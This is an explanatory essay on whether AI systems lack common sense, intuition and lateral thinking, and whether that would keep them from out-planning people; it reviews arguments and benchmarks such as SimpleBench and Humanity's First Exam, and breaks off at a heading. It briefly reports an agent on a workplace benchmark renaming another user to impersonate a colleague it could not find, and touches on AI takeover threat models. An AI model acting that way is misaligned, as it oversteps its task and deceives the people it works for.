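# Do AI systems lack intuition and common sense, and would that stop them from out-planning humans?

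## What exactly does the objection claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work for which people use their minds, such as answering questions, playing chess or planning a delivery route. Some researchers worry that a capable enough AI system could pursue a goal that people oppose and out-plan them, that is, choose its moves and foresee theirs so well that they fail to stop it. A common reply is that people have common sense, intuition and a gift for the unexpected idea, whereas a machine only computes or simulates, so that in a contest of plans the people would win. Call that reply the objection. Philosophers, engineers, a professor of storytelling and newspaper contributors have all put it forward, seldom in the same form. As an argument it has three premises and a conclusion:

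1. People have common sense, intuition and lateral thinking.
2. Machines lack these abilities, or have much less of them.
3. Planning against people requires these abilities.
4. So AI cannot out-plan people.

The conclusion follows only if premise 3 means that a planner needs common sense. If common sense merely helps, a machine might make up for a shortage of it with speed, memory or the number of plans it can try. The words "much less" in premise 2 leave another gap, since a machine with half a person's common sense fails only if half is too little for the job. And if premise 2 describes the machines of 2020, the conclusion applies only to those machines.

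### Three different abilities

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of things and people that most adults share, and the ability to apply it unprompted. For example, a guest whose host says "take anything you like from the fridge" knows not to take the insulin. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay from around the end of 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis trace the problem to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In 1959 McCarthy saw that the facts people find too obvious to state are the hard ones to give a machine. Part of the difficulty is the frame problem, which is how a machine can tell what an action leaves unchanged.

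Intuition is fast judgement that comes from recognising patterns, without step-by-step reasoning. A mother hears her son say "fine" on the phone and knows he has had a bad day, though she could not say what was different about his voice. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus centred his case against AI on this kind of skill. Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, rejects the definition, which he associates with the psychologists Herbert Simon and Daniel Kahneman. In *Why AI Will Never Defeat Primal Intelligence*, he argues that young children are better at intuition than at pattern matching, and that intuition is really spotting exceptions, such as a rainbow at night. But a rainbow at night surprises only someone who has learned when rainbows appear. Spotting an exception depends on knowing the pattern, so the usual definition can cover Fletcher's cases.

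Lateral thinking means solving a problem by dropping an assumption that its usual framing suggests. For example, a lorry is stuck under a low bridge, and bystanders are discussing how to lift the bridge or cut down the load when somebody suggests letting air out of the tyres.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A chess master might have the intuition to see the right move at a glance, because the position resembles hundreds of earlier ones, but lack the common sense to wear boots in the snow and the lateral thinking to solve a riddle. A neighbour who dresses for the weather and is good at riddles may have no intuition for chess. Premise 2 therefore makes three separate claims about machines, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other two.

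### The machines and the tests

Most of the current argument is about language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer and act. A reasoning model is a language model with additional training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and receives the results of each. For example, it might search a website, read the results and then fill in a form. A harness is the software around a model that controls what information it receives, what is kept for later and what it can do during a task. The same model can do better or worse in a different harness.

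Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The human baseline is the score that a sample of people gets on the same tasks. A system's score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because 60% is poor on a test where most people get 95% but respectable on one where most get 65%.

Marcus and Davis discuss a benchmark that illustrates how these parts of the objection are connected. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere built TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace with 175 tasks such as arranging meetings and reimbursing travel bills. The best agent of late 2024, running on Claude 3.5, completed 24% of them. That figure is two years old and is weak evidence about current agents, but the errors are still instructive. One agent had to write its answers to a file whose name ended in ".docx". It wrote plain text, though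 an office worker would have inferred from the name that a Word document was wanted. Another agent needed to ask a particular colleague a question on the company's chat system. When it could not find that person, it changed a different user's name to match.

Marcus and Davis place this trick halfway between ingenious and absurd, and by the definitions above it is a little of both. The agent dropped an assumption that the task suggested, that the list of users is fixed. But it also missed what any employee knows, that renaming someone does not turn them into another person. Machines, like people, can show a little of one ability while lacking another.

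### How strong is premise 2?

"Machines lack these abilities" can mean that no machine could ever have them (the impossibility version), that systems built like today's cannot have them (the design version), or that today's systems do not have them yet (the not-yet version). Writers often move between these versions. Robert J. Marks, a professor of computer engineering, did so in a 2020 interview that appears in Mind Matters' *AI Is Not Nearly Smart Enough to Morph Into the Terminator*. He said that AI "will never be creative" and "will never understand", but that it "currently" had "no common sense". The first two claims are the impossibility version and the third is the not-yet version, so a machine that later acquired common sense would not refute his claims about creativity and understanding.

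One version of the objection is that human-level AI is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend this version in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that mathematics cannot model such a system in a form that would run inside a computer. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), they compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and claim that nobody can engineer a machine to rival the cognition of a crow. They kept the core argument in the second edition (2025).

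Landgrebe and Smith argue that because we can't model a brain, we can't build a machine that matches what it does. That inference is doubtful. Even if nobody ever writes usable equations for the human nervous system, a machine can do some of the same work, as a pocket calculator adds without containing a model of the clerk it replaced. To reach their conclusion, Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no other kind of mechanism could produce equally good plans, which is much harder to prove than that brains can't be modelled.

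The computer scientist Peter Denning bases his objection on knowledge instead of mathematics. His publisher's 2026 announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, summarises it. He argues that common sense and intuition are part of tacit knowledge, which people have in their bodies and cannot put into words. Computers can process only what someone has encoded, so he concludes that they cannot acquire tacit knowledge. His main example is Cyc, a project that tried to write common sense down. After 40 years it had about 25 million entries, still too few for an expert system to perform like an expert.

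Denning rejects a founding assumption of the field. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Cyc is good evidence that this does not work in practice. It is weaker evidence about language models, because their developers do not describe common sense to them but leave them to pick up what they can from text. Denning replies that words are only symbols of meanings, so a system that handles words never gets at the meanings. Yet he also expects artificial neural networks to form their own tacit knowledge that humans cannot read, which is an odd concession if he aims to show that machines must remain unintelligent.

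A single clear counterexample would refute the impossibility version. Smith, one of its defenders, accepts that machine learning can beat people in "completely rule-determined confined settings", so the counterexample would have to be a machine that does as well as people in an open setting, where nobody has written down the rules, rather than in a game like chess. A defender could still answer that the machine merely imitates understanding. That may matter a good deal in the philosophy of mind, but a plan that works equally well has the same effect on the people it is aimed at, whether or not the machine understands it.

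**Systems built like today's cannot.** In the design version of the objection, the problem is the method itself. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that command in war needs abduction, which is reasoning from scattered clues to the likeliest explanation, while machine learning works by induction, generalising from past cases, and that more data and computing power would not turn one into the other. Two Goldman Sachs authors quoted in Fortune (2026) write that language models complete patterns but "lack the internal sense of the world those patterns describe". An essay in Mind Matters (2024) applies the same idea to lateral thinking. It argues that Alexander Fleming made his discovery by noticing something he had not expected, whereas a language model is designed to give the statistically best answer and hence the expected one. This argument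 fits a model that only predicts text better than it fits an agent, which acts, observes what happens and can encounter a result that nobody predicted.

Marcus and Davis, the most careful critics in this group, find faults in three methods. Simulating the physics of a scene, as a video game does, works well only when the task is prediction, the physical model and the information about the scene are accurate, and a precise answer is useful. Practical problems often don't meet all of these conditions. Training on vast amounts of text removed the blunders they had found in the language model GPT-3 in 2020, but Davis then found new ones, including a model's answer that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora produced clips that broke the laws of physics. Marcus and Davis write that "any one example can be fixed, but examples keep rolling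 in".

Marcus and Davis don't rule out common sense in a machine. Davis wrote a 1990 textbook on how to represent it in a computer, the two published a detailed symbolic model of how to reason about containers, and in their 2019 book they urged researchers to get on with "building machines equipped with common sense". Marcus has since told Marketplace (2025) that world models, which are internal representations of how things behave, are the key to general AI. In Communications of the ACM, he writes that he likes AI and thinks it may do great good, though not in its present generative form. Fletcher, by contrast, says in *Ohio State's Angus Fletcher*, an interview in the Spring 2026 issue of Ohio State Alumni Magazine, that world models or quantum hardware would make no difference, because logic gates cannot support imagination or common sense. Citing Marcus and Fletcher together for "AI has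 no common sense" hides their disagreement over whether better engineering could provide it.

A system of the same kind would count as evidence against the design version if, with more data or further training but no new component, it reliably did what the critics said its design ruled out. People can disagree about what counts as the same kind. When OpenAI's reasoning model o1 wrote a small program to do a geometric calculation, it was using a tool outside the language model itself, so a critic could credit the tool for the result.

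**Today's systems do not yet have common sense.** Test results can settle this version of the objection, though the answer can change from one year to the next. Mind Matters' *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth*, an essay of February 2020, says that "Machines lack common sense". It also leans towards the design version, since it argues that neither hand-written rules nor masses of data can solve the problem. The essay proposes that a system has common sense if it can get the gist of a newspaper's front page. It relies on the Winograd schema, a type of question that asks who or what a pronoun refers to. In one example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence, and the reader has to say who "they" are. The essay reports that a Google team got only about 60% on such questions, where guessing gives about 50%. Marks cited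 the same test later in 2020.

To refute the not-yet version, a current model would have to match the human baseline on questions whose answers could not have been in its training data, and do so consistently over repeated runs and small changes of wording. A few silly errors do not establish the premise either. The blog Astral Codex Ten interprets Marcus as arguing that AI systems lack a faculty for modelling the world because they make mistakes no human would make. It replies that people have no such tidy faculty either, only messy habits of thought that often come close. The blogger also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, and the comparison is a fair reminder that premise 1 describes people at their best.

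### Why would a plan need these abilities?

Premise 3 gets the least defence. In the fullest one, Fletcher argues that computers do well in stable settings with plenty of data, while people evolved to act when information is scarce, as it inherently is in a contest with other people. He also argues that "Plans are plots are stories", and that AI cannot plan because it cannot think in stories. Hunter and Bowen make a similar argument about command, and Landgrebe and Smith devote a chapter to why machines will not master social interaction. A related argument holds that nobody, human or machine, can predict people far enough ahead for an elaborate plan to work, but that would limit human planners as well.

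One can test premise 3 separately from premise 2. If a machine failed everyday questions that a child can answer but still beat skilled people in a contest where they were trying to stop it, premise 2 could still be true, but premise 3 would be false, at least for contests of that kind.

Several writers combine this objection with a separate argument about motive. Chris Gousmett, a retired information management professional, wrote in the Otago Daily Times in 2026 (*Is it possible that AI could outsmart humans?*) that an AI system has no self, so it "cannot develop a goal to pursue" or find ways of reaching one. Fletcher likewise says that AI has no desires and that people who do not want it to do something should not prompt it. Whether a machine could want anything is a separate question from whether it could plan well, since a person can supply the goal. Gousmett himself allows that a programmer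 might build in something destructive. Only his claim that AI cannot find ways to reach a goal belongs to the objection. The agent that renamed a user is a small counterexample to that claim, because people had set the task and the agent came up with the absurd method.

Someone can accept premise 2 and still think AI is dangerous. The 2020 essay in Mind Matters ends by saying that a world full of fast computers without common sense is dangerous. In PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), Marcus said that companies should not be left to police themselves. Denning thinks human-level AI may never come, but he expects networks of agents below that level to be "quite capable of creating severe problems for humans", and he ranks this threat above a takeover by superintelligent machines.

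## Have computers acquired common sense?

For most of the history of AI, computers plainly lacked common sense. That claim is much harder to defend now. On written questions about everyday life, the best models of late 2026 score about as well as the small groups of people who took the same tests. The models do worse with pictures, and they sometimes get a question wrong a minute after getting it right.

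### Rules written by hand

McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) describes a program that would store facts as sentences of formal logic and deduce from them what to do. In his example, the user wants to get to the airport, and the program is given the facts that the user is sitting at a desk at home, that the car is also at home, and that people can walk short distances and drive longer ones. It deduces that the user should walk to the car and drive to the airport. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, commenting on the paper, asked whether calling a taxi would be cheaper. The program had been given no facts about taxis and had no way to detect that they were missing.

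Ten years later McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They ran into it while trying to prove something trivial, that one person can telephone another. In simplified form, the program has one fact and two rules:

- Pat has a telephone.
- If Pat looks up a number in the directory, Pat then knows the number.
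- If Pat has a telephone and knows the number, Pat can make the call.

The obvious plan is to look up the number and then dial. The program checks this plan one situation at a time. After the look-up, it can prove that Pat knows the number. But it can't prove that Pat has a telephone, because it was given that fact only for the situation before the look-up, and it has no rule that Pat still has a telephone after looking up a number. The programmer has to add that rule, and another for every other pairing of an action with a fact that the action doesn't change. A program with 100 actions and 1,000 facts could need up to 100,000 extra rules.

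Logicians later found compact ways to state that a fact persists unless some listed action changes it, which removed most of the extra rules. But someone still had to list what each action changes, and everyday actions have many side effects. Carrying a tray across a room, for example, also moves the cups on it and the tea in them.

Douglas Lenat accepted that people would have to write such knowledge down. In 1984 he started Cyc, the project that Denning uses as his main example. Cyc could reason correctly from its hand-written rules and still reach conclusions that no person would consider. In one well-known case, it had a rule that people have no electrical parts and received a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. The question makes sense if Fred and the razor in his hand count as one object, and nobody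 had thought to write a rule that they don't.

A language model has no such list of rules. It has learned from many stories in which people look up numbers and make calls while the telephone stays put, so it will normally leave the telephone where it was. This avoids the frame problem without solving it in McCarthy's sense, because nothing guarantees that the model will continue correctly. Unlike a program that works by proof, which either has the rule it needs or lacks it, a language model can get the same thing right nineteen times and wrong the twentieth. Much recent testing therefore measures reliability, meaning how consistently a model is right over repeated runs and small variations of a task.

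### Tests that turned out to be too easy

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema in 2011 as a test that a program could not pass with cheap tricks. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. To tell which, a reader needs to know that a thing must be smaller than its container. Grammar doesn't help, and counting which words usually occur together shouldn't help much either, since the two sentences are almost identical. In the first public contest, in 2016, the best program got 58% of the questions right.

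*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and colleagues, reports that systems built on language models were scoring more than 90% on the challenge by 2019. The figure of about 60% that Mind Matters reported in February 2020 was therefore already out of date. Davis and Marcus did not conclude that machines had acquired common sense, and *WinoGrande* (2019) provided some evidence for their view. For that paper, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 44,000 new problems of the same type and removed those that could be solved by word association. On the remaining problems, the best system scored 79% and people scored 94%.

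HellaSwag, a test that Rowan Zellers and colleagues released in 2019, has a similar history. Each item describes the start of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running off, and offers four continuations, three of them written by a machine. People picked the right one more than 95% of the time, while the best models of 2019 did so less than 48% of the time. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

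Pavel Chizhov and colleagues then examined the items in *What the HellaSwag?* (2025) and found bad grammar, misleading prompts and items with two equally good answers. When they deleted the scene or replaced it with the filler text "Lorem ipsum", more than 65% of the models' choices stayed the same. A model that has not seen the scene cannot work out what happens next in it, so it most likely picks the ending that reads most like ordinary English.

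High scores on HellaSwag are therefore poor evidence that a model has common sense, but they don't show that it lacks common sense, because the same model might also do well on sound questions. Davis counted 139 commonsense benchmarks in a 2023 survey and judged many of them flawed, so the problem is not limited to HellaSwag.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a benchmark of questions meant to be easy for people and hard for models. It has 213 questions, each with six possible answers, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, so guessing would score about 17%. The questions are about space, time and social life, and some are trick questions. A model answers each question five times, and its score is the average.

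| Who answered | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | version of August 2024 |
| o1-preview | 41.7% | 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% | version of June 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% | November 2025 |
| Claude Fable | 81.9% | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | September 2026 |
| Nine people | 83.7% | human baseline |

The scores up to November 2025 come from that month's SimpleBench leaderboard, and the June 2026 score comes from Doroshenko's newsletter of new benchmark records. Some time later, the SimpleBench team crossed out the statement on its website that people outperform every tested model. The score that overtook the human baseline appears to be Claude Fable 5.1's. The only record of it is Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which gives the leaderboard for 8 September 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro just behind at 86.5%. Tabbit, a web browser company, warns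 that it could not recheck the original, so the exact figure is less certain than the fact that SimpleBench withdrew its claim. The developers of both models have since released newer ones, and ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, has entries for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 from November 2026.

A three-point lead over people on SimpleBench is small compared with the uncertainty in the human score. Nine participants each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, which makes 225 answers, or about one per question. Even if those answers were independent, the sampling error would be about five points in either direction. The participants were also not a cross-section of the public, since all were native English speakers with at least secondary-school mathematics. The best models have caught up with people on SimpleBench, but it is unclear whether they have moved ahead.

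According to Epoch AI, the instructions also tell the model that it is an expert who picks "the most realistic answer". This gives models a little help that a person with common sense would not need, because it hints that the obvious calculation may be irrelevant.

### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) gave models no hint of that kind. It has 100 questions in 20 categories of five, each category built around a particular trap. In one question, the user's internet connection is down, and the choice is between googling the problem and phoning the provider. In another, a boat needs repair and its owner can walk or sail to the dock, which is 100 metres along the shore, a variant of a well-known question about walking or driving to a car wash. The right answer depends on a hidden constraint, the unstated fact that the boat has to be at the dock.

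Tang put the questions to eight models with no further instructions and had another language model mark the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%. GPT-5.4 with thinking got 74.0%, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 39.7%. The hardest categories, with an average of 40% across the models, were hidden constraints and questions about what somebody can see from where they are standing. Questions about runaway growth, such as lily pads that double every day, were the easiest at 95%, perhaps because such puzzles are common in the training text. When Tang translated the questions into Chinese, the average fell only from 66.6% to 64.0%, so the failures don't come from quirks of English wording.

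Tang calls BrainBench's questions trivially easy for humans but acknowledges that the benchmark has no formal human baseline. They probably are easy, but SimpleBench's questions look easy too, and its nine volunteers missed about one in six. Until a sample of people takes BrainBench, 80.3% could be far below the human score or quite close to it. On three of the 100 questions, every model was wrong on every run. These may be real blind spots, or the answer key may be doubtful, and answers from a few dozen people would probably show which.

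The number of runs is also unclear. Tang reports asking each question ten times but gives a total of 300 answers per model, which is three per question. The category results are also consistent with three runs. Tang reports changes of 26.7 and 33.3 percentage points, which correspond to four and five answers out of the 15 that each category would have with three runs. With ten runs, each category would have 50 answers, so scores could change only in multiples of two points.

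This weakens two of Tang's findings. The first is about consistency, the share of questions that a model gets right on every run. The best model scored 74.0%, but with only three runs per question, and getting three out of three right is much easier than getting ten out of ten. The second is what Tang calls the overthinking paradox, that extra thinking helps in some categories and hurts in others. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 points in one category when it was allowed to think, a difference of only three answers. The overall benefit of thinking was also small, about three points for each of the two models.

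All eight models are now old. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2, and Anthropic's newer models include Claude Fable 5.2. SimpleBench scores rose quickly over the same months, so BrainBench's figures from early 2026 are out of date.

### Everyday logic

Reasoning models get much of their extra training on mathematics and science problems, which might make them better at proofs but worse at following ordinary conversation. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, October 2026) looked for this effect using arguments on which textbook logic and everyday judgement differ. If a host says that a guest may have cake or fruit, most people conclude that the guest may have cake, though standard formal logic does not allow that step. Formal logic does allow the step from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie", which hardly anyone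 would accept.

The researchers wrote or generated 200 such arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns. Some patterns served as controls, because logic and everyday judgement agree on them. The researchers asked seven models whether each conclusion followed, did not follow or was undetermined. The four reasoning models were nearly perfect on the controls. Where logic and everyday judgement differed, their answers tended to match logic. For example, they almost always answered that "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside" follows from "2 + 2 is not 5".

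The three models without reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgement when the prompt told them to think step by step. In some cases an ordinary model did better than a reasoning model built from the same base model, which suggests that the later training caused the difference. When the researchers told the models to judge by plausibility, relevance and common sense, all of them moved towards everyday answers, but only part of the way. The models were much better at following an instruction to judge by formal logic.

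Logic teachers ask whether a conclusion "follows", so a model that gives the textbook answer may not have misunderstood the question. Giving the textbook answer after being told not to is less defensible. But the study took its everyday answers from the literature in logic and linguistics, with experts in logic choosing the examples, rather than from a survey of ordinary people. And none of the seven models was at the frontier. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, got only 22.1% on SimpleBench in November 2025, when the top score was 76.4%. The study shows that a certain kind of training can make a model's reasoning less like everyday reasoning, but it provides little evidence about whether GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 reason in this way.

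### Humanity's First Exam

The most thorough recent test of easy questions is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026. It is meant to measure how often models fail at things most people can do, instead of how hard a problem they can solve. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

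The team drew up a list of elementary skills from social media posts showing silly mistakes by new models, then wrote new questions. Each question had to be easy to explain and answerable by people without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

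Each of these seed questions has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The 136 families of four make 544 prompts. Of these, 316 combine text with an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

The team tested 18 models, all of them without web search or other tools, and scored them in several ways:

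- pass@1 is the share of prompts that a model gets right on a single try.
- pass@4 is the share that it gets right at least once in four tries.
- pass^4 is the share that it gets right on all four tries.
- Family pass^4 is the share of families in which it gets all four prompts right on all four tries.

The last of these is the main measure. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that it requires 16 right answers out of 16, so one wrong answer fails the whole family. A more lenient measure, family pass@4, requires what Faisal describes as solving the family at least once.

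Among 18 models current in early December 2026, the five best got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try and 100% on family pass@4. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which counts only the families a model gets completely right. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on family pass^4. On the latter measure, Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, adds that scores shift with the amount of computing a model spends on each answer, so small differences in rank mean little.

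#### What the drop from 98% to 86% means

Some of the drop follows from arithmetic alone. If a model gets each answer right with probability 0.98 and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting 16 right in a row is 0.98 to the 16th power, or about 72%. The chance is 70% at Astra's actual accuracy of 97.8%, and 52% at 96%, the bottom of the top five's range.

The models scored far higher than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Astra got 92.4% instead of the expected 70%, and the top five averaged 85.8% instead of somewhere between 52% and 72%. So the mistakes are concentrated in a small number of families, and the models are right nearly every time on the rest.

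Astra's scores give a rough idea of how concentrated its mistakes are. It fell short on 7.6% of families, about ten of the 136, and 2.2% of all its answers were wrong. If all the wrong answers were in those ten families, Astra was wrong about 29% of the time there and never elsewhere. It still solved some problems in those families, since the top five solved every family at least once. These results suggest that Astra is unreliable in a few areas rather than liable to fail at any moment on anything.

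Rojas points out that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most multi-step tasks, because errors compound. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would have an even chance of getting through 31 steps. But if the errors cluster in certain weak spots, a task that avoids them could run for much longer. A task that depends on a weak spot at every step might fail almost at once, and asking the model again would not reliably help.

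#### How do people do on it?

Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, lower than the top five models. The comparison is rough because the raters' figure seems to cover only the seed questions. The selection of questions favoured people, though. A seed question stayed in the exam only if at least three of four raters had answered it correctly and at least one of the five older models had got it wrong. It is striking that the best models still came out ahead on a single try, and this somewhat undercuts the idea that people always get these questions right.

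No human score exists for 16 right answers out of 16, and one would be hard to obtain because a person who is asked the same question four times remembers the answer. People surely make fewer random slips than models on some of these questions and more on others, but nobody has measured this. The exam therefore shows that models are not perfectly reliable on easy questions, but not that they are less reliable than people.

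#### Mostly a test of eyesight

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols. That makes sense if the model misperceived the image to begin with. If it sees six mugs where there are five, reasoning for longer won't correct the count.

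Miscounting mugs because of poor eyesight does not show a lack of common sense. The exam's category for commonsense and physical reasoning, which covers such things as gravity and whether objects continue to exist when out of sight, has four families, or 16 of the 544 prompts. Another eight prompts test reasoning about cause and effect. Many of the others involve following formatting rules, manipulating symbols or doing sums. So the exam is good evidence about reliability and vision, but weak evidence about common sense as premise 2 uses the term. Someone who uses the 85.8% to argue that machines still have no common sense is mostly citing mistakes of another kind.

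Claude Fable 5.1 led on SimpleBench in September 2026, but its successor was well behind GPT-6.2 Astra on Humanity's First Exam. Images may explain the difference, since SimpleBench is all text and more than half of the exam's prompts come with an image.

### The jagged frontier

Kelly and colleagues attribute their results to the "jagged frontier", meaning that models can be very good at hard tasks and poor at easy ones. They contrast the miscounted mugs with Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Alpöge found the computer-checked proof with Claude in November 2026.

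The phrase comes from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks such as thinking up new products, consultants with access to GPT-4 worked faster and did better work than those without it. The researchers also included a business problem chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities, and on this problem consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The two kinds of task looked about equally hard to the consultants, so they had little warning of where GPT-4 would make their work worse. Newer models have moved the frontier a good way since then, but Humanity's First Exam suggests that it is still jagged.

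A language model's score on easy questions is a poor predictor of how well it could plan a campaign against somebody. Much of the force of the objection comes from judging machines the way we judge people, whose everyday competence is a fairly good guide to their competence at harder things. A person who cannot count the mugs on a table, for example, is unlikely to be a good accountant.

### Whose common sense?

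All these tests assume that sensible people agree on the answers. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts examined how far that is true in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They asked 2,046 people to rate 4,407 claims, saying whether they agreed with a claim and whether they thought most others would. A claim counted as common sense to the extent that people agreed on it and knew that they did.

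People agreed most on plainly worded factual claims about the physical world, and agreement fell quickly on other kinds of claims. Whiting and Watts also looked for claims that everyone in a large group accepted. The more people they included, the fewer claims remained, and even fairly small groups shared only a small part of the list. Skill at reading others' feelings affected how closely a person's views matched other people's, but age and gender made little difference.

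This kind of disagreement affects the answer keys of common-sense tests. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Shramay Palta and colleagues had people rate how plausible each possible answer was for 250 questions from two older benchmarks. On more than a fifth of the questions, the answer people found most plausible was not the one in the key. Someone with excellent common sense would lose marks on a test like that, and a model could gain them by learning how question writers think.

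The newer tests are less exposed to this. Most of their questions are about plain physical facts, such as whether a boat must be at the dock to be repaired there or whether a picture shows steam over a mug, and Whiting and Watts found the most agreement on matters of this kind. But SimpleBench also covers social life, where people agree less, and a question could stay in Humanity's First Exam even if one in four raters had given a different answer. When the human baseline is 84% or 91%, some of the missing points are slips, but others may come from reasonable people reading a question differently. This makes a model's last few points on such a test hard to interpret.

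Tuan Dung Nguyen, Watts and Whiting tested models without an answer key. In *Empirically Evaluating Commonsense Intelligence in Large Language Models with Large-Scale Human Judgments* (2025), they treated each model as one more survey respondent and measured how well its judgements agreed with those of the population. Most of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below the median person, and some small open-weight models did better than larger commercial ones. The result still matters alongside the SimpleBench scores because knowing what other people take for granted is a different skill from getting the right answer, and a model can improve at one without improving at the other.

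## When a model fails an easy question, what is missing?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user posted a question that four chat assistants had just got wrong. It asked whether someone who wants their car washed should walk or drive to the nearest car wash, 50 metres from home. All four assistants recommended walking. The question leaves unstated that the car must be at the car wash, and it spread because it looks like a clear demonstration of premise 2.

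Whether failing an easy question shows a lack of common sense depends on why the model fails. A model lacks a piece of common sense if it hasn't learned what happens at a car wash. If it has learned this but still answers "walk" when asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car, it has a different fault, which may be easier to repair.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, ran the best-known early test. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes how the company made each model choose between "drive" and "walk" and give its reasoning. On the first try, 42 of the 53 chose walking. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five were right every time, 33 were never right and 15 were right on some runs.

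Most of the wrong answers included sensible reasons for walking short distances, such as saving fuel. Some of the right answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first try because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

Opper also had a company called Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, with the same two options. Of these, 71.5% said drive, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected.

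The figure is hard to interpret because of how Rapidata recruits people. According to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, users of apps such as Candy Crush and Duolingo can spend a few seconds on a task instead of watching an advert. Some presumably tap any answer to get back to the app. Rapidata says it tests new users with questions it knows the answers to and keeps a running reliability score for everyone, but Opper's write-up doesn't say whether Opper used those scores to filter the answers.

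Random tapping could account for the whole shortfall. Half of the people who tap at random will hit "drive", so if 57% of respondents tapped at random and everyone else answered correctly, 71.5% would have chosen "drive". If nobody tapped at random, 28.5% of respondents missed the constraint. The true share who missed it is somewhere between zero and 28.5%, and a larger sample would not narrow that range.

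Wunderlich also compares the human score of 71.5% with GPT-5's seven correct runs out of ten, and concludes that the two are about equally reliable. But the human score comes from asking many people once each, and GPT-5's comes from asking one model ten times. Perhaps 71.5% of people would say "drive" every time and the rest never would, in which case most people are far more reliable than GPT-5 on this question.

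### Three explanations

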